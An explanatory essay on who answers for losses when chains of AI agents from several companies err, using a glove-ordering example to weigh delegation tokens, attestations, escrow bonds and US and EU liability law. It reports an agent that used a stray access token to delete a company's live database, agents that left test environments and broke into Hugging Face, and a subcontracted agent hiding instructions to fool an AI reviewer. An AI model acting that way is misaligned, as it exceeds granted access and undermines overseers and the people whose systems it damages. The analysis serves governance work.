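An agent that sub-delegates passes on only the authority that the sub-task requires, which Tomašev and colleagues call privilege attenuation. They suggest a digital token that each holder can restrict further before passing it on. For example, one agent's token might give access to a company's file store, while the next agent's version allows it only to read a single folder.

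In the glove order, the permissions might narrow like this:

| From | To | Permission |
|---|---|---|
| A | B | Read stock records and past orders; spend up to $1,000 on gloves |
| B | C | Read stock records |
| B | D | Make one payment of up to $1,000 to a glove supplier |

With these limits, D could not have paid $4,000, no matter what B told it. But they would not have detected C's mistake. If C had reported 80 boxes instead of 40, D's payment of $800 would have gone through and the clinic would have wasted $400.

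For high-stakes work, the permission would last only as long as the task and might need a person's approval. If monitoring software detected suspicious behaviour, it would cancel the tokens all along the chain. Tomašev and colleagues point out that an agent may be good at a task but bad at judging who else can do it. They would therefore restrict which permissions an agent may grant, and have some agents consult an outside verifier before sub-delegating.

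### Checking work at one remove

In a chain A → B → C, A has a contract with B, and B has one with C, but A has none with C. A may be unable to monitor C, and B may not want to reveal its supplier to its client. The proposal is therefore for A to monitor only B, and to rely on attestations for everything further down:

1. C finishes its part and sends B the result with a signed statement about the work.
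2. B checks the result against its contract with C.
3. B writes and signs a report on C's performance. In the paper's example, the report gives a quality score of 0.87 and the computing time used.
4. B sends A its finished work, together with the attestations from further down the chain.
5. A checks B's own work, then uses the attestations to check that B verified C's.

A longer chain repeats these steps at every link. The delegator can check the result by inspecting it directly or hiring an auditor. It can also ask for a cryptographic proof that a program ran correctly on certain data, and this proof need not reveal the data. Or it can have several agents judge the result and reward those that agree with the majority.

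B wants to hide its supplier, C, from A, but handing over the whole chain of attestations would reveal it. C could sign under a pseudonym, but then A would know less about whose work it was relying on.

### Who pays for the gloves

The proposal assigns liability through the contracts between agents. Each agent answers for the whole task it accepted, and agents "cannot absolve themselves of accountability by blaming subcontractors". If A delegates a task to B, B subcontracts it to C, and C's work causes a loss, A holds B liable and B seeks recourse from C. Since software cannot pay damages, the contracts have to bind the organisations behind the agents.

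B's operator therefore owes the clinic, A's principal, the full $3,600. What it can recover depends on its own contract with C's operator.

| Terms | Clinic loses | B's operator loses | C's operator loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| B's operator can recover everything from C's | $0 | $0 | $3,600 |
| Recovery from C's operator capped at $1,000 | $0 | $2,600 | $1,000 |
| C's operator cannot pay | $0 | $3,600 | $0 |
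| Clinic's claim on B's operator capped at $500; full recovery from C's | $3,100 | $0 | $500 |

This is much simpler for the clinic than failure attribution, because the clinic doesn't have to find out that C exists. But it depends on the terms the clinic accepted at the start, and on B's operator being able to pay.

The contractual shares reflect what the operators negotiated, unlike the equal Shapley shares of $1,800. With full recovery, C's operator bears the entire loss even though B ignored its procedure. C's operator would therefore be wise to insist on a clause making its liability depend on B's check.

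The terms also affect whether B checks C's work. If C again miscounts in 10% of runs, the expected loss each time B skips the comparison is $360. B's operator bears none of that with full recovery, but $260 of it with the $1,000 cap. The cap therefore gives B's operator a reason to make sure B does the comparison, even though it seems to favour C's operator.

### Liability firebreaks

In a long chain, it may be unreasonable to expect the person at the start to audit a distant sub-delegatee, and responsibility can get lost along the way. To prevent this, Tomašev and colleagues propose liability firebreaks. These are points, fixed by contract, at which an agent must do one of two things:

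- assume full liability for everything that happens further down the chain, in effect insuring the user against other agents' failures; or
- stop and ask the human principal for renewed authority.

"Intelligent AI Delegation" recommends stricter firebreaks before irreversible actions, such as a financial trade. In the glove order, the natural place for one is just before B tells D to pay. The table assumes recovery from C's operator is capped at $1,000.

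| What happens at the firebreak | Clinic loses | B's operator loses | C's operator loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| B's operator assumes liability and keeps its claim on C's | $0 | $2,600 | $1,000 |
| B's operator assumes liability and gives up that claim | $0 | $3,600 | $0 |
| B stops, and the clinic rejects the order | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| B stops, and the clinic approves 400 boxes | $3,600, if approval releases B's operator | $0 | $0 |

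The first two rows differ because the paper calls the assumed liability "non-transitive" without explaining what that means for B's operator. It could mean that B's operator bears the loss permanently. It could also mean only that B's operator cannot tell the clinic to recover its money from C's operator instead. B's operator could then still pursue C's operator after paying the clinic, as an insurer can pursue whoever caused a fire. This second reading gives the same result as the ordinary rule, except that the firebreak would help a clinic that had accepted a $500 cap, because full liability would remove the cap.

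This insurance would cost an average of $72 per order, because 2% of orders result in a $3,600 loss at the error rates assumed for the replays. That is a lot to add to a $400 purchase, so B's operator would have a strong reason to fix the check instead.

Having an agent stop to ask a person for approval helps only if the person sees the right information. Someone at the clinic who saw "400 boxes" would probably reject the order. If B had stopped earlier, before asking C to count, it would have asked whether C may read the stock records, and approval would not have prevented the loss. Frequent questions also lead people to approve without reading. Tomašev and colleagues would therefore reserve interruptions for uncertain or critical decisions, and they warn against adding people to a chain merely to absorb liability.

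The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a similar worry about approval requests. Its August 2026 blog post *Back to the Future* compares them to an attack in which criminals send login prompts until the victim approves one.

### Credentials for owners and agents

None of these contracts can work unless the parties can establish which organisation stands behind an agent and what it allowed the agent to do. Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, propose a credential that records this as

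(owner, agent, permission, start time, end time)

In one example, Alice allows her trading agent to trade up to $50,000 for 30 days. She signs the credential granting this permission with her private cryptographic key, so she cannot easily deny later that she granted it. The system allows a trade only if Alice owns the agent, has granted that permission for that time, and has not revoked it.

In the example, a revocation takes about four minutes to become final, and an agent could act in the meantime. Any trade above $10,000 therefore has to wait about 13 minutes, which gives Alice about nine minutes to react and stop a suspicious one. That delay would hardly matter for gloves, but it would be a serious problem in a chain that normally finishes in seconds.

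The framework also addresses operators who build a good reputation with one model and then secretly switch to another. It records a hash, a short code computed from the registered model's weights, and monitors for changes in behaviour. In the worked example, it raises an alarm when an agent's usual response time rises from 200 to 280 milliseconds. Ramil and colleagues acknowledge that it would not detect a different model that behaved almost identically. They support the framework with proofs and the worked example, but not with a trial.

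The main gap for the glove order is that these credentials run only from an owner to its own agent. One credential could show that the clinic lets A spend $1,000 on gloves until Friday, and another that B belongs to B's operator. But the definition doesn't provide a way for A to pass part of its permission to B, or B to D. Each handoff would need a new credential, tied to the previous one and no broader than it. The narrowing tokens that Tomašev and colleagues describe are meant to provide this.

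A valid credential would show that D had permission to pay, but not that the clinic needed 400 boxes. It also identifies an owner by a cryptographic key, so someone still has to connect the key to a company that the clinic can sue.

### What current standards provide

Tomašev and colleagues found that A2A had no standard place for a chain of signatures or a cryptographic proof, and no structured way to negotiate scope, cost and liability before a task starts. The client simply accepted a task the other agent had marked as completed. This criticism was made in February, a month before A2A's first stable version, so some of it may be outdated, though Eon's engineers have reported related gaps.

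Payment protocols address part of the problem. AP2, a protocol for payments by agents, uses signed mandates that authorise an agent to spend its principal's money. A mandate can cap losses and records who authorised what. However, Tomašev and colleagues note that AP2 does not check that the work was done, hold payment until it is, or provide a way to get the money back.

NIST's work on agent identity and authorization is still at an early stage. In February, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, asked the public how to handle agents that act "on behalf of" someone. Their proposed project focuses on agents inside an enterprise and initially excludes external agents from untrusted sources, the kind an open mesh would contain. Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the notice for a talk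 on 10 November, reports over 600 formal responses and still refers to the demonstration project as a planned one.

Some of the technical parts already exist. According to NIST, established standards such as OAuth 2.0 can give agents their own short-lived, narrowly limited credentials. The Transaction Tokens specification, which aims to narrow authority as it passes along a chain of people and agents, is still in development. In September, NIST (2026) also finalised guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse. These guidelines would help stop a thief from using B's token, but they would not address B's order of too many gloves, because B was entitled to use the token.

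The OpenID Foundation, which develops standards for online identity, sees much the same limits in current frameworks. Its *New whitepaper tackles AI agent identity challenges* describes them as a secure baseline for today's agents, with gaps to close before large-scale use. The white paper, *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), includes recursive delegation in changing networks of agents among its use cases. The Paypers' *OpenID Foundation warns of security flaws in AI agent identity* lists recursive delegation among the unsolved challenges, and adds that existing systems can manage agents within one organisation but struggle when agents work across platforms.

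The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, is developing ODIS, an open standard for identity and delegation across organisations. For now, companies that wanted the full chain of contracts would probably have to build much of it themselves.

### Signatures on unchecked work

An attestation from B is only as reliable as B's checks. In the glove order, B could skip the comparison and still sign a report that C's count was fine. The signature would be genuine, and A would have no reason to object.

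Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a trusted third party certify B's monitoring. But a certificate would probably show only that B has a procedure for comparing orders, and B already had one. They also propose that the delegator specify the required evidence before work begins, which is a better safeguard. For a programming task, this could be a signed log of the tests. For the gloves, A could demand a record showing the new order beside the last five. If B could not produce the record, the contract would not release the money. If B did produce it, A could see that 400 was far too many.

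Even a cryptographic proof can show only that C's program added up the stock records correctly, not that the records themselves were right. A dishonest C might also hide instructions in its output that trick an AI reviewer into approving it, which the paper lists as a security threat.

Liability partly makes up for weak attestations. If B's operator has to pay for C's mistakes regardless of what B signed, the clinic risks less by relying on a weak attestation. The clinic needs reliable attestations most when nobody in the chain can cover the loss.

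### Collecting the money

B's promise to accept liability is worth only what B's operator can pay. "Intelligent AI Delegation" therefore proposes an escrow bond, money that the delegatee's side deposits before starting work. The work then counts as successful unless the delegator challenges it within a set period by depositing a matching bond. If software cannot settle the dispute, a panel of human experts or AI agents decides. An error discovered after the period ends affects only the delegatee's reputation.

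Cheap work can cause losses far larger than any likely bond. A sample bid in the paper is $5 for a job, with a 50-cent bond. The figures are only illustrative, but if C had counted the gloves on those terms, its bond would have covered about 0.01% of the clinic's loss. C's operator would be unlikely to lock up the full $3,600 to win a $5 job. Under the matching-bond rule, a larger bond would also make it more expensive for the clinic to complain.

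Firebreaks have the same problem. An operator with almost no assets risks little by assuming full liability, so the clinic would need proof of insurance as well as the operator's promise. Ramil and colleagues concede that their credentials can show who is liable but cannot force anyone to pay more than the collateral already locked up.

Reputation gives operators another reason to behave well, but they can game it. Tomašev and colleagues mention agents that accept only easy tasks and attackers that create many false identities. "Intelligent AI Delegation" proposes replacing a single reputation score with signed credentials for particular skills. These would help a client judge whether an agent can count stock, though an operator with a bad record could still try to return under a new name.

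### What checking costs and where it fails

Verification takes time and money, an extra cost that Tomašev and colleagues call a reliability premium. They accept that short, predictable, low-stakes tasks should bypass the whole procedure. For other tasks, they suggest offering different levels of service, with more thorough verification at a higher price. They warn that people with less money may then end up with unverified work, and that agents competing on price may drop their safety checks. To address this, they propose guaranteeing everyone a minimum level of reliability and making checks compulsory for tasks such as financial transactions.

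It makes sense to require B to compare each order with past ones, since this would cost almost nothing. An outside audit is harder to justify. If the expected loss is $72 an order, an audit that caught every such error would be worth buying only if it cost less than $72, so requiring a $100 audit of every glove order would cost the clinic more than the mistakes.

Some tasks cannot be checked conclusively, however much the parties spend. The paper's example is designing a compelling logo, which requires a person to say what they like and give repeated feedback. Splitting a task into parts does not always help. Every part of a market forecast, for example, can pass its check while the forecast as a whole is poor. Tomašev and colleagues concede that people may disagree even when the criteria are precise, and rely on arbitration for such cases. The parties cannot know the outcome of arbitration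 in advance, which removes some of the benefit of having a contract.

Contract-first decomposition also gives up some of what makes delegation useful. A clinic that asks an agent to restock gloves wants it to handle problems that nobody listed beforehand. The more precisely the contract specifies the tests, the less room the agent has to use its own judgment, which makes it more like a tool.

### Faults that many agents share

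All these checks are weaker if the agents run on the same model. If B and C share a model, B may misread the stock record the same way C does and sign the attestation in good faith. Rewarding agents that agree with the majority could make this worse, because three reviewers that share a fault would receive the reward over a fourth that gets the answer right.

Shared faults also undermine firebreaks as insurance. Suppose 1,000 clinics each place one glove order through B's operator. If errors occurred independently in 2% of orders, about 20 clinics would lose a total of $72,000, which a charge of $72 an order would cover. If an update to a shared model made every agent miscount and skip its check on the same day, the losses would total $3.6 million.

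Tomašev and colleagues recognise this danger, which they call cognitive monoculture, and warn that it could cause cascading failures. But the defences they list, such as secure computing environments, restricted permissions and encrypted messages, do little about it. Choosing B, C and their reviewers from different model families would address it more directly, but this requires knowing which model each agent runs on. The model hash that Ramil and colleagues propose would help, because agents built from the same release have the same hash. But even slight retraining changes the hash, so two agents could appear unrelated and still share most of their faults.

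## The law: who pays when agents of several companies cause a loss

Suppose the clinic sues to recover the $3,600 it wasted on gloves. A contract like the ones Tomašev and colleagues propose would largely settle who pays, so assume the clinic accepted B's offer to restock gloves without any agreement about losses. Assume also that the clinic is in California and runs A itself.

### Software cannot be a defendant

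The clinic has to sue the companies behind agents B, C and D, not the agents themselves, because software is not a legal person. It cannot own money, owe a debt or appear in court. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a summary of US agency law that judges often follow, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them.

In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia rejected Air Canada's suggestion that its website chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom the chatbot had misinformed about fares. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, expect such arguments to keep failing.

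California has since ruled out a similar defence by statute. AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Other defences remain available, so C's operator could still blame B's operator for the skipped check.

A legislature could make software a legal person, as it has done with companies. The legal scholar Waltermann argues that AI systems can be legally responsible even if they are not "real agents", and rejects the worry that other parties would use them to avoid responsibility. The first point is persuasive, since companies have no minds either. But a company can have assets to pay damages. If C were a legal person with no money, the clinic could sue it and collect nothing, unless the law also required someone to fund C.

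### Whether the clinic must keep the gloves

Cancelling the purchase would be cheaper than suing anyone, but the clinic can't get out of it just because nobody there approved it. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which California and nearly every other US state have adopted, two electronic agents can form a binding contract even if no person reviewed it.

Courts sometimes release a buyer from a mistaken contract if the seller had reason to know of the mistake. A supplier that had always sold the clinic about 40 boxes might have reason to question an order for 400, but a new supplier would not. If the supplier also used software to take the order, the court would have to decide whether a sales history that no employee looked at gave the supplier reason to know of the mistake.

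### Agency law and sub-agents

In law, an agent is a person or company that agrees to act on another's behalf and under the other's control. B's operator may fit this description. Under the *Restatement*, an agent that appoints a sub-agent is responsible to its principal for what the sub-agent does. B's operator would then have to answer for C's miscount even if B had done its own work perfectly. The clinic would need to prove that:

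1. B's operator agreed to act for the clinic, and did not merely sell it a service;
2. B's operator appointed C's operator to do part of that work; and
3. C's mistake happened in the course of that work.

The second point is awkward because B chose C while carrying out the task, without anyone at B's operator making that choice. In a June 2026 post for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, Srinivasan argued that this breaks the chain of authority. She writes that respondeat superior, the rule that makes employers liable for what employees do at work, requires a principal who authorised the agent's specific actions, and that no human chose this combination of agents.

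That probably overstates the difficulty. Courts regularly hold employers liable for acts they never approved, if the acts were part of the employee's job. Finding someone to count the stock was part of restocking the gloves. If B is also an instrument of its operator, B's choice of C was the operator's choice.

Control is a bigger obstacle. Gabison and Xian point out that vicarious liability, meaning liability for someone else's wrong, does not normally cover wrongs by independent contractors, and that courts identify contractors by looking at the contract and the degree of control. C's operator probably serves many clients and decides for itself how C counts, so B's operator would argue that it bought a count from an outside business.

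### Negligence

If that argument succeeds, the clinic can still claim that B's operator was itself careless. Gabison and Xian describe two such claims, negligent selection (choosing an agent without reasonable checks) and negligent supervision (failing to monitor or control it). They suggest that a person's choice of the first agent can be negligent selection, but that when this agent picks others, the claim is more likely to be negligent supervision. A court would therefore ask whether B's operator took reasonable care in overseeing how B chose and checked its suppliers.

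The US judge Learned Hand gave a well-known test for reasonable care in 1947. Leaving out a precaution is careless if

cost of the precaution < probability of the loss × size of the loss

Skipping B's comparison causes an average loss of $360 at the error rates assumed earlier, far more than the comparison costs, so skipping it was careless. A recount by C would save only $72 on average, because B normally catches four out of five errors, so C's operator was careless only if a recount would have cost less than $72. The more C can rely on B, the less C is to blame, as in Chockler and Halpern's measure of blame.

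Another obstacle for the clinic is that its loss was purely financial. Negligence law mainly protects people against injury and property damage, and courts often reject claims for financial loss alone. Two exceptions might help. An agent owes its principal a duty of care, so this rule would not bar the clinic's claim against B's operator if the clinic could prove an agency relationship. A business that carelessly supplies false information to guide someone's transaction can also be liable for the resulting financial loss. C's report of 400 boxes fits that exception quite well if C's operator knew that the count was for a client such as the clinic. But the clinic must have relied on the information reasonably, and C's operator would argue that B had past orders to compare it with and ignored them.

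A lawsuit gives the clinic one advantage over the outside investigators in earlier sections, because a court can order B's operator to hand over B's instructions and trace. But getting those records through the court and hiring an expert to interpret the trace could easily cost more than $3,600. Small-claims courts are cheaper but generally don't let parties demand this kind of evidence before the hearing.

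### Several wrongdoers and one loss

*Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a real case from April 2026 in which a coding agent destroyed the live database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental businesses. The agent came from Cursor and ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It had a problem with a credential, found an access token for PocketOS's cloud provider in an unrelated file, and used it to delete the storage volume that held the database. Only one agent acted, but a court could question four companies: PocketOS, which left the token in the file; Cursor, which built the agent; Anthropic, which trained the model; and the cloud provider, whose service accepted the command.

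When several parties' wrongs combine to cause one loss, a court can divide the loss by fault or make each party liable for all of it (joint and several liability). A party that pays more than its share can claim the excess from the others. California uses joint and several liability for financial losses. A court might, for example, put 50% of the fault on B's operator, 40% on C's and 10% on the clinic for letting A order without a spending limit.

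| Situation | B's operator pays | C's operator pays | Clinic bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both operators can pay, under either rule | $1,800 | $1,440 | $360 |
| C's operator is bankrupt, loss divided by fault | $1,800 | $0 | $1,800 |
| C's operator is bankrupt, joint and several liability | $3,240 | $0 | $360 |

Srinivasan argues that without a record of each handoff, a plaintiff faces a nearly impossible task and a court has no basis for dividing the fault. When nobody can work out who contributed what, Gabison and Xian expect courts to hold every party liable for the full loss (joint and several liability), partly to avoid a battle of experts. Both can be right, because they concern different stages of a case. The clinic must first show that each defendant did something wrong that contributed to the loss. Joint and several liability only spares it from then having to prove each defendant's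 share.

California courts have occasionally helped with the first step too. In *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), a patient had his appendix removed and woke up with an injured shoulder. He could not know who had hurt him, so the state's supreme court let the case proceed against all the doctors and nurses who had been in charge of him and left it to them to explain what had happened. The clinic could argue that it also could not see what B, C and D did. But the medical staff had worked together on one patient, and courts may hesitate to extend the rule to companies whose software interacted for a few seconds.

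### Product liability

A person harmed by a defective product can usually claim without proving that the manufacturer was careless. Gabison and Xian explain that in the US the defect can lie in the design, the manufacture or the warnings, and the injured person can claim against any company in the supply chain. Whether software counts as a product or a service depends on the facts of the case. Gabison and Xian think that agents become more like services as they become more autonomous, which would make negligence the more natural test.

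Most US states also bar product liability claims for purely financial loss, so a claim over the gloves would probably fail. Product liability would matter more if B had ordered latex gloves by mistake and a patient with a latex allergy had fallen ill.

That patient would then have to show which product was defective. Under the component parts doctrine, the maker of a sound component is not normally liable when another company builds it into a defective product. Srinivasan notes that the doctrine assumes a fixed set of parts. If B picks C during the task, a court has to decide whether B's developer "assembled" a product whose components it never specified. If C was sound and B used it badly, the patient's best claim is probably against B's developer.

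The EU has rewritten its rules for cases like the patient's in a new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853), which expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. A court can order a defendant to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the defendant refuses. It can also presume a defect or a causal link where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, provided the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. But the directive covers only products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, so agents already in use fall under the older rules. Only natural persons can claim, so the clinic cannot if it is a company, and the directive does not cover purely financial losses.

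### Providers and deployers under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has been in force since August 2024 and applies in stages. It places duties on providers, which develop a system and put it on the market, and on deployers, which use one in their work. Esade's *Who's really in charge?* explains that these duties depend mostly on how people use a system, with stricter requirements for high-risk uses in areas such as healthcare and employment. Deciding which emergency patients to treat first would be a high-risk use, but ordering gloves doesn't become one just because a clinic does it.

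The Act requires automatic logs and human oversight for high-risk systems, and deployers must keep the logs for at least six months. Those duties would give the clinic much of the evidence it lacks. Most of them were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027 for uses on the Act's main list. The provider of a high-risk system must also have a written agreement with the suppliers of its components and tools. A provider whose agent finds suppliers while working probably could not comply.

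Article 50 of the Act requires, among other things, that people know when they are dealing with an AI system, which is little help to a clinic whose agent dealt with other agents. Forkast said enforcement of the article would begin on 2 August 2026. It also reported in July that the EU's AI Office had only preliminary thoughts about rules for agents.

Even a clear breach of the Act would not entitle the clinic to compensation, because the Act creates no right to damages. The Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make negligence claims easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) reports renewed calls for legislation and discusses with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, the gaps left by the withdrawal. For now, the clinic would mostly depend on its own country's contract and negligence law.

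### What US officials have said

*Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new rules for keeping AI safe, that experts warn US law may not cover rogue agents, and that Congress is drafting bills. A policy that relies on lawsuits works only if victims find it worth suing. The glove order suggests that many would not, unless they could combine their claims in large numbers.

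Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), takes a similar position. At a Reuters event on 25 September, described in Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*, he said that it was not the time for new laws. He also criticised companies for describing agents as if they were people, which he regards as a way to avoid liability. He argued that when a person tells a tool to do something and it does, nobody asks "what do we do about the tool?" He added that "audit trails tell the real story".

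Ferguson's comparison explains why some company must answer for an agent, but not which company, since both A's owner and B's operator could be described as having told a tool to buy gloves. The comparison works well for D, which paid the amount it was told to pay, but less well for B, which chose another company's software and relied on its answer.

Zweifel-Keegan reports that the FTC is also formally investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, the evaluator that studied the July incident. The inquiry covers agents' safety controls, consumer data and cases where agents left their test environments. In October, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the agency had confirmed that it subpoenaed the two AI companies over possible consumer protection violations.

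Holland & Knight (2026) note that the FTC pursues companies that make false claims about their AI products, but will not restrict a tool merely because someone could misuse it. In December 2025 the agency set aside an earlier order against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. Private parties can't sue under the law the FTC enforces, so an FTC case against B's operator would not in itself give the clinic a claim.

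Hacking law fits even less well. In Senate testimony described by Zweifel-Keegan, Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm pointed out that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act applies only if a person intentionally accesses a computer. No one at OpenAI appears to have intended its agents to break into Hugging Face. *They can book trips and manage work projects* (Chesterman, 2026) argues that the law can deal with many of the mistakes agents make but has more trouble when delegation becomes loss of control. This distinction separates the glove order, which was a mistake, from the July incident, which was a loss of control.

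### Where the gaps are

Gabison and Xian apply existing doctrines to agents, but acknowledge that these may not be adequate for agents that make important decisions without full human oversight. They see one difficulty in how little principals know about what their agents are doing. They analysed systems of up to a few tens of agents and did not expect systems of a hundred or more to be widely deployed soon. The July incident involved 1,200 agents, although in a test and not a commercial service.

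Srinivasan argues that the gap lies in the doctrines themselves, which assume that a human authorised a particular system and that somebody can identify its developer. The glove order only partly supports this, because the clinic can identify B's operator and has a reasonable claim against it under agency law or negligence. Her argument is stronger for people who dealt with none of the companies, such as the allergic patient, and for cases where every agent worked as intended but their combination caused harm. AB 316 would stop each company from blaming its AI, but would not settle how a court should divide the loss between them.

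Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, finds that essential gaps in liability remain, especially for the developers of AI models. In the glove order, these developers trained the models behind B, C and D. They have no contract with the clinic and took no part in the order, and they can argue that the operators knew how often the models made mistakes. But if one model caused the same miscount at a thousand clinics, its developer might be able to prevent the losses most cheaply. Gabison and Xian mention a theory that whoever can prevent a loss most cheaply should be liable for it. Under current law, the developer might lose money only if operators switched to another model.

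### Naming a human owner for every agent

Organisations often try to avoid such uncertainty by making a named person accountable for each agent. The idea goes back at least to 1979, when an IBM training manual stated that a computer must never make a management decision because it "can never be held accountable" (quoted in Burke, 2026, *Agency and Accountability in the Age of Agentic AI*).

In September 2026, *MIT Sloan Management Review* and Boston Consulting Group asked an international panel of experts whether responsible governance that treats agents as autonomous decision makers will fail. According to SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026), 72% of the 29 who answered agreed or strongly agreed that it will, 17% disagreed to some degree and 10% were neutral. Tshilidzi Marwala of United Nations University, who disagreed, argued that such governance does not necessarily fail.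 Katia Walsh of Apollo Global Management thought treating agents as decision makers might be fine when the stakes are low.

The article on the panel recommended both naming "a human accountable for every decision" and governing the whole system, including the developers who built it and the company that deploys it. SmarterArticles points out that these recommendations are in tension, and that naming a person is much easier than creating a system of shared responsibility.

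The named person risks taking the blame for something they could not control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this a moral crumple zone in a 2019 paper of that name. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argued that the human operator of an automated system can absorb the blame and so protect the technology and the organisation behind it.

One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a light in the control room showed only that the system had signaled it to close. The operators misread the situation and received much of the blame, although the control room's designers had given them misleading information. Another is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots suddenly had to fly the plane by hand,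 a skill that automation had given them little chance to practise.

Something similar can happen in ordinary office work. Christine Lee, Bilge Mutlu and Min Kyung Lee interviewed 16 US workers in healthcare, finance and management who regularly used AI to support decisions. According to SmarterArticles, in some jobs the AI effectively made the decision, such as refusing a loan, and the worker had to explain and defend it to the customer. One finance worker said the system "kind of leaves us in the dark". The study shows that workers can end up in this position, but the sample was too small and unrepresentative to show how often, and the researchers did not interview managers or customers.

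Suppose B's operator names its purchasing manager as B's owner. If B places hundreds of orders an hour, the manager will soon be approving them without reading them, a problem that O'Reilly calls alert fatigue. *The 'human exception' in AI governance* (Hardoon, 2026) criticises rules that examine the AI closely but assume that the person overseeing it is reliable. The manager also has no access to C's records and may not have written the instruction that B ignored.

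Naming the manager would do little to help the clinic's claim. The company remains liable for what its employees do at work, and it has more money than they do. The clinic would have someone to call, but the manager might be fired over a decision they never saw.

Naming a person as an agent's owner is more useful if that person can switch the agent off, set its spending limit and see its trace, and if the company still bears the loss. Even then, the glove order would have four owners, each controlling one agent and none in charge of the whole chain. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (Burgess, 2026) argues that an agent's owner is ultimately responsible for it, but warns against looking for a human scapegoat, since there may be no traceable link between a decision and any particular person. These positions are compatible if the owner is a company.

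### Strict liability, insurance and compulsory records

Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm its agents cause even if it took all reasonable care. SmarterArticles mentions a Harvard group's proposal to classify agents as medieval English law classified dogs, foxes and wolves, so that whoever controls an agent is liable for it. For chains of agents, Srinivasan suggests presuming that the coordinating agent's developer bears primary responsibility unless it can show otherwise. The clinic could then claim from B's side without proving that B was careless.

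This need not cost much when errors are predictable. If B always makes its comparison, which misses one large error in a hundred, and C miscounts in 10% of runs, the average loss is 0.1 × 0.01 × $3,600 = $3.60 an order, which B's operator could add to its price. Losses that nobody can predict are more difficult. Gabison and Xian note that providers don't know how customers will use their agents, and so may resist a risk they cannot quantify. Some might stop offering agents for anything important. Gabison and Xian also object that making only the coordinating agent's side liable gives the other agents' makers no reason to improve. B's operator could give C's maker a reason by dropping C or claiming the money back, but only if it has a real choice of suppliers or a contract that allows a claim.

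Compulsory insurance would address the case of the bankrupt operator in the earlier table. Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 is a model. If an insured self-driving car causes an accident, the insurer pays the victim first and then recovers the money from whoever was at fault. That can include the manufacturer, although Gabison and Xian describe Britain's legislation in this area as shielding AI providers. Under a similar scheme for AI agents, the clinic would claim from the insurer of B's operator, and the insurers would dispute C's role among themselves.

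Agents have a much shorter claims history than cars, which insurers have covered for a century. Cars also crash mostly one at a time, while a fault in a shared model could produce thousands of claims on the same day. Insurers may therefore refuse to cover agents. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. If insurers do refuse, a law requiring every operator to buy insurance could leave the market to the few large companies able to cover their own losses.

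Srinivasan would prefer to start with compulsory records. The record of each handoff would have to show which agent acted, who developed it, what instructions it received and what it produced, and there would be a standard way to verify each agent's identity. In the glove order, the records would show C's miscount and the procedure B skipped. The clinic would still need someone to interpret them, and automated methods often identify the wrong agent.

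Records also arrive too late to prevent a loss. *Delegation Without Living Governance* (2026) argues that after-the-fact accountability fails because agents act at machine speed, and that an investigation finished in 2027 "cannot undo what happened in 2025". But companies that expect to pay for losses have a reason to prevent them, for instance by making D refuse large orders. The objection is stronger when the harm is irreversible or too large for any company to pay for.

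A record requirement would also do little if the company being sued could lose the record without consequence. The EU's new directive suggests a solution, because it applies a presumption against defendants that refuse to disclose evidence. If a similar rule covered financial losses and missing records, B's operator could defend itself with a record showing that B had compared the order with past ones. If it had kept no record, the court would presume that B had skipped the check, and the clinic would not have to prove it.
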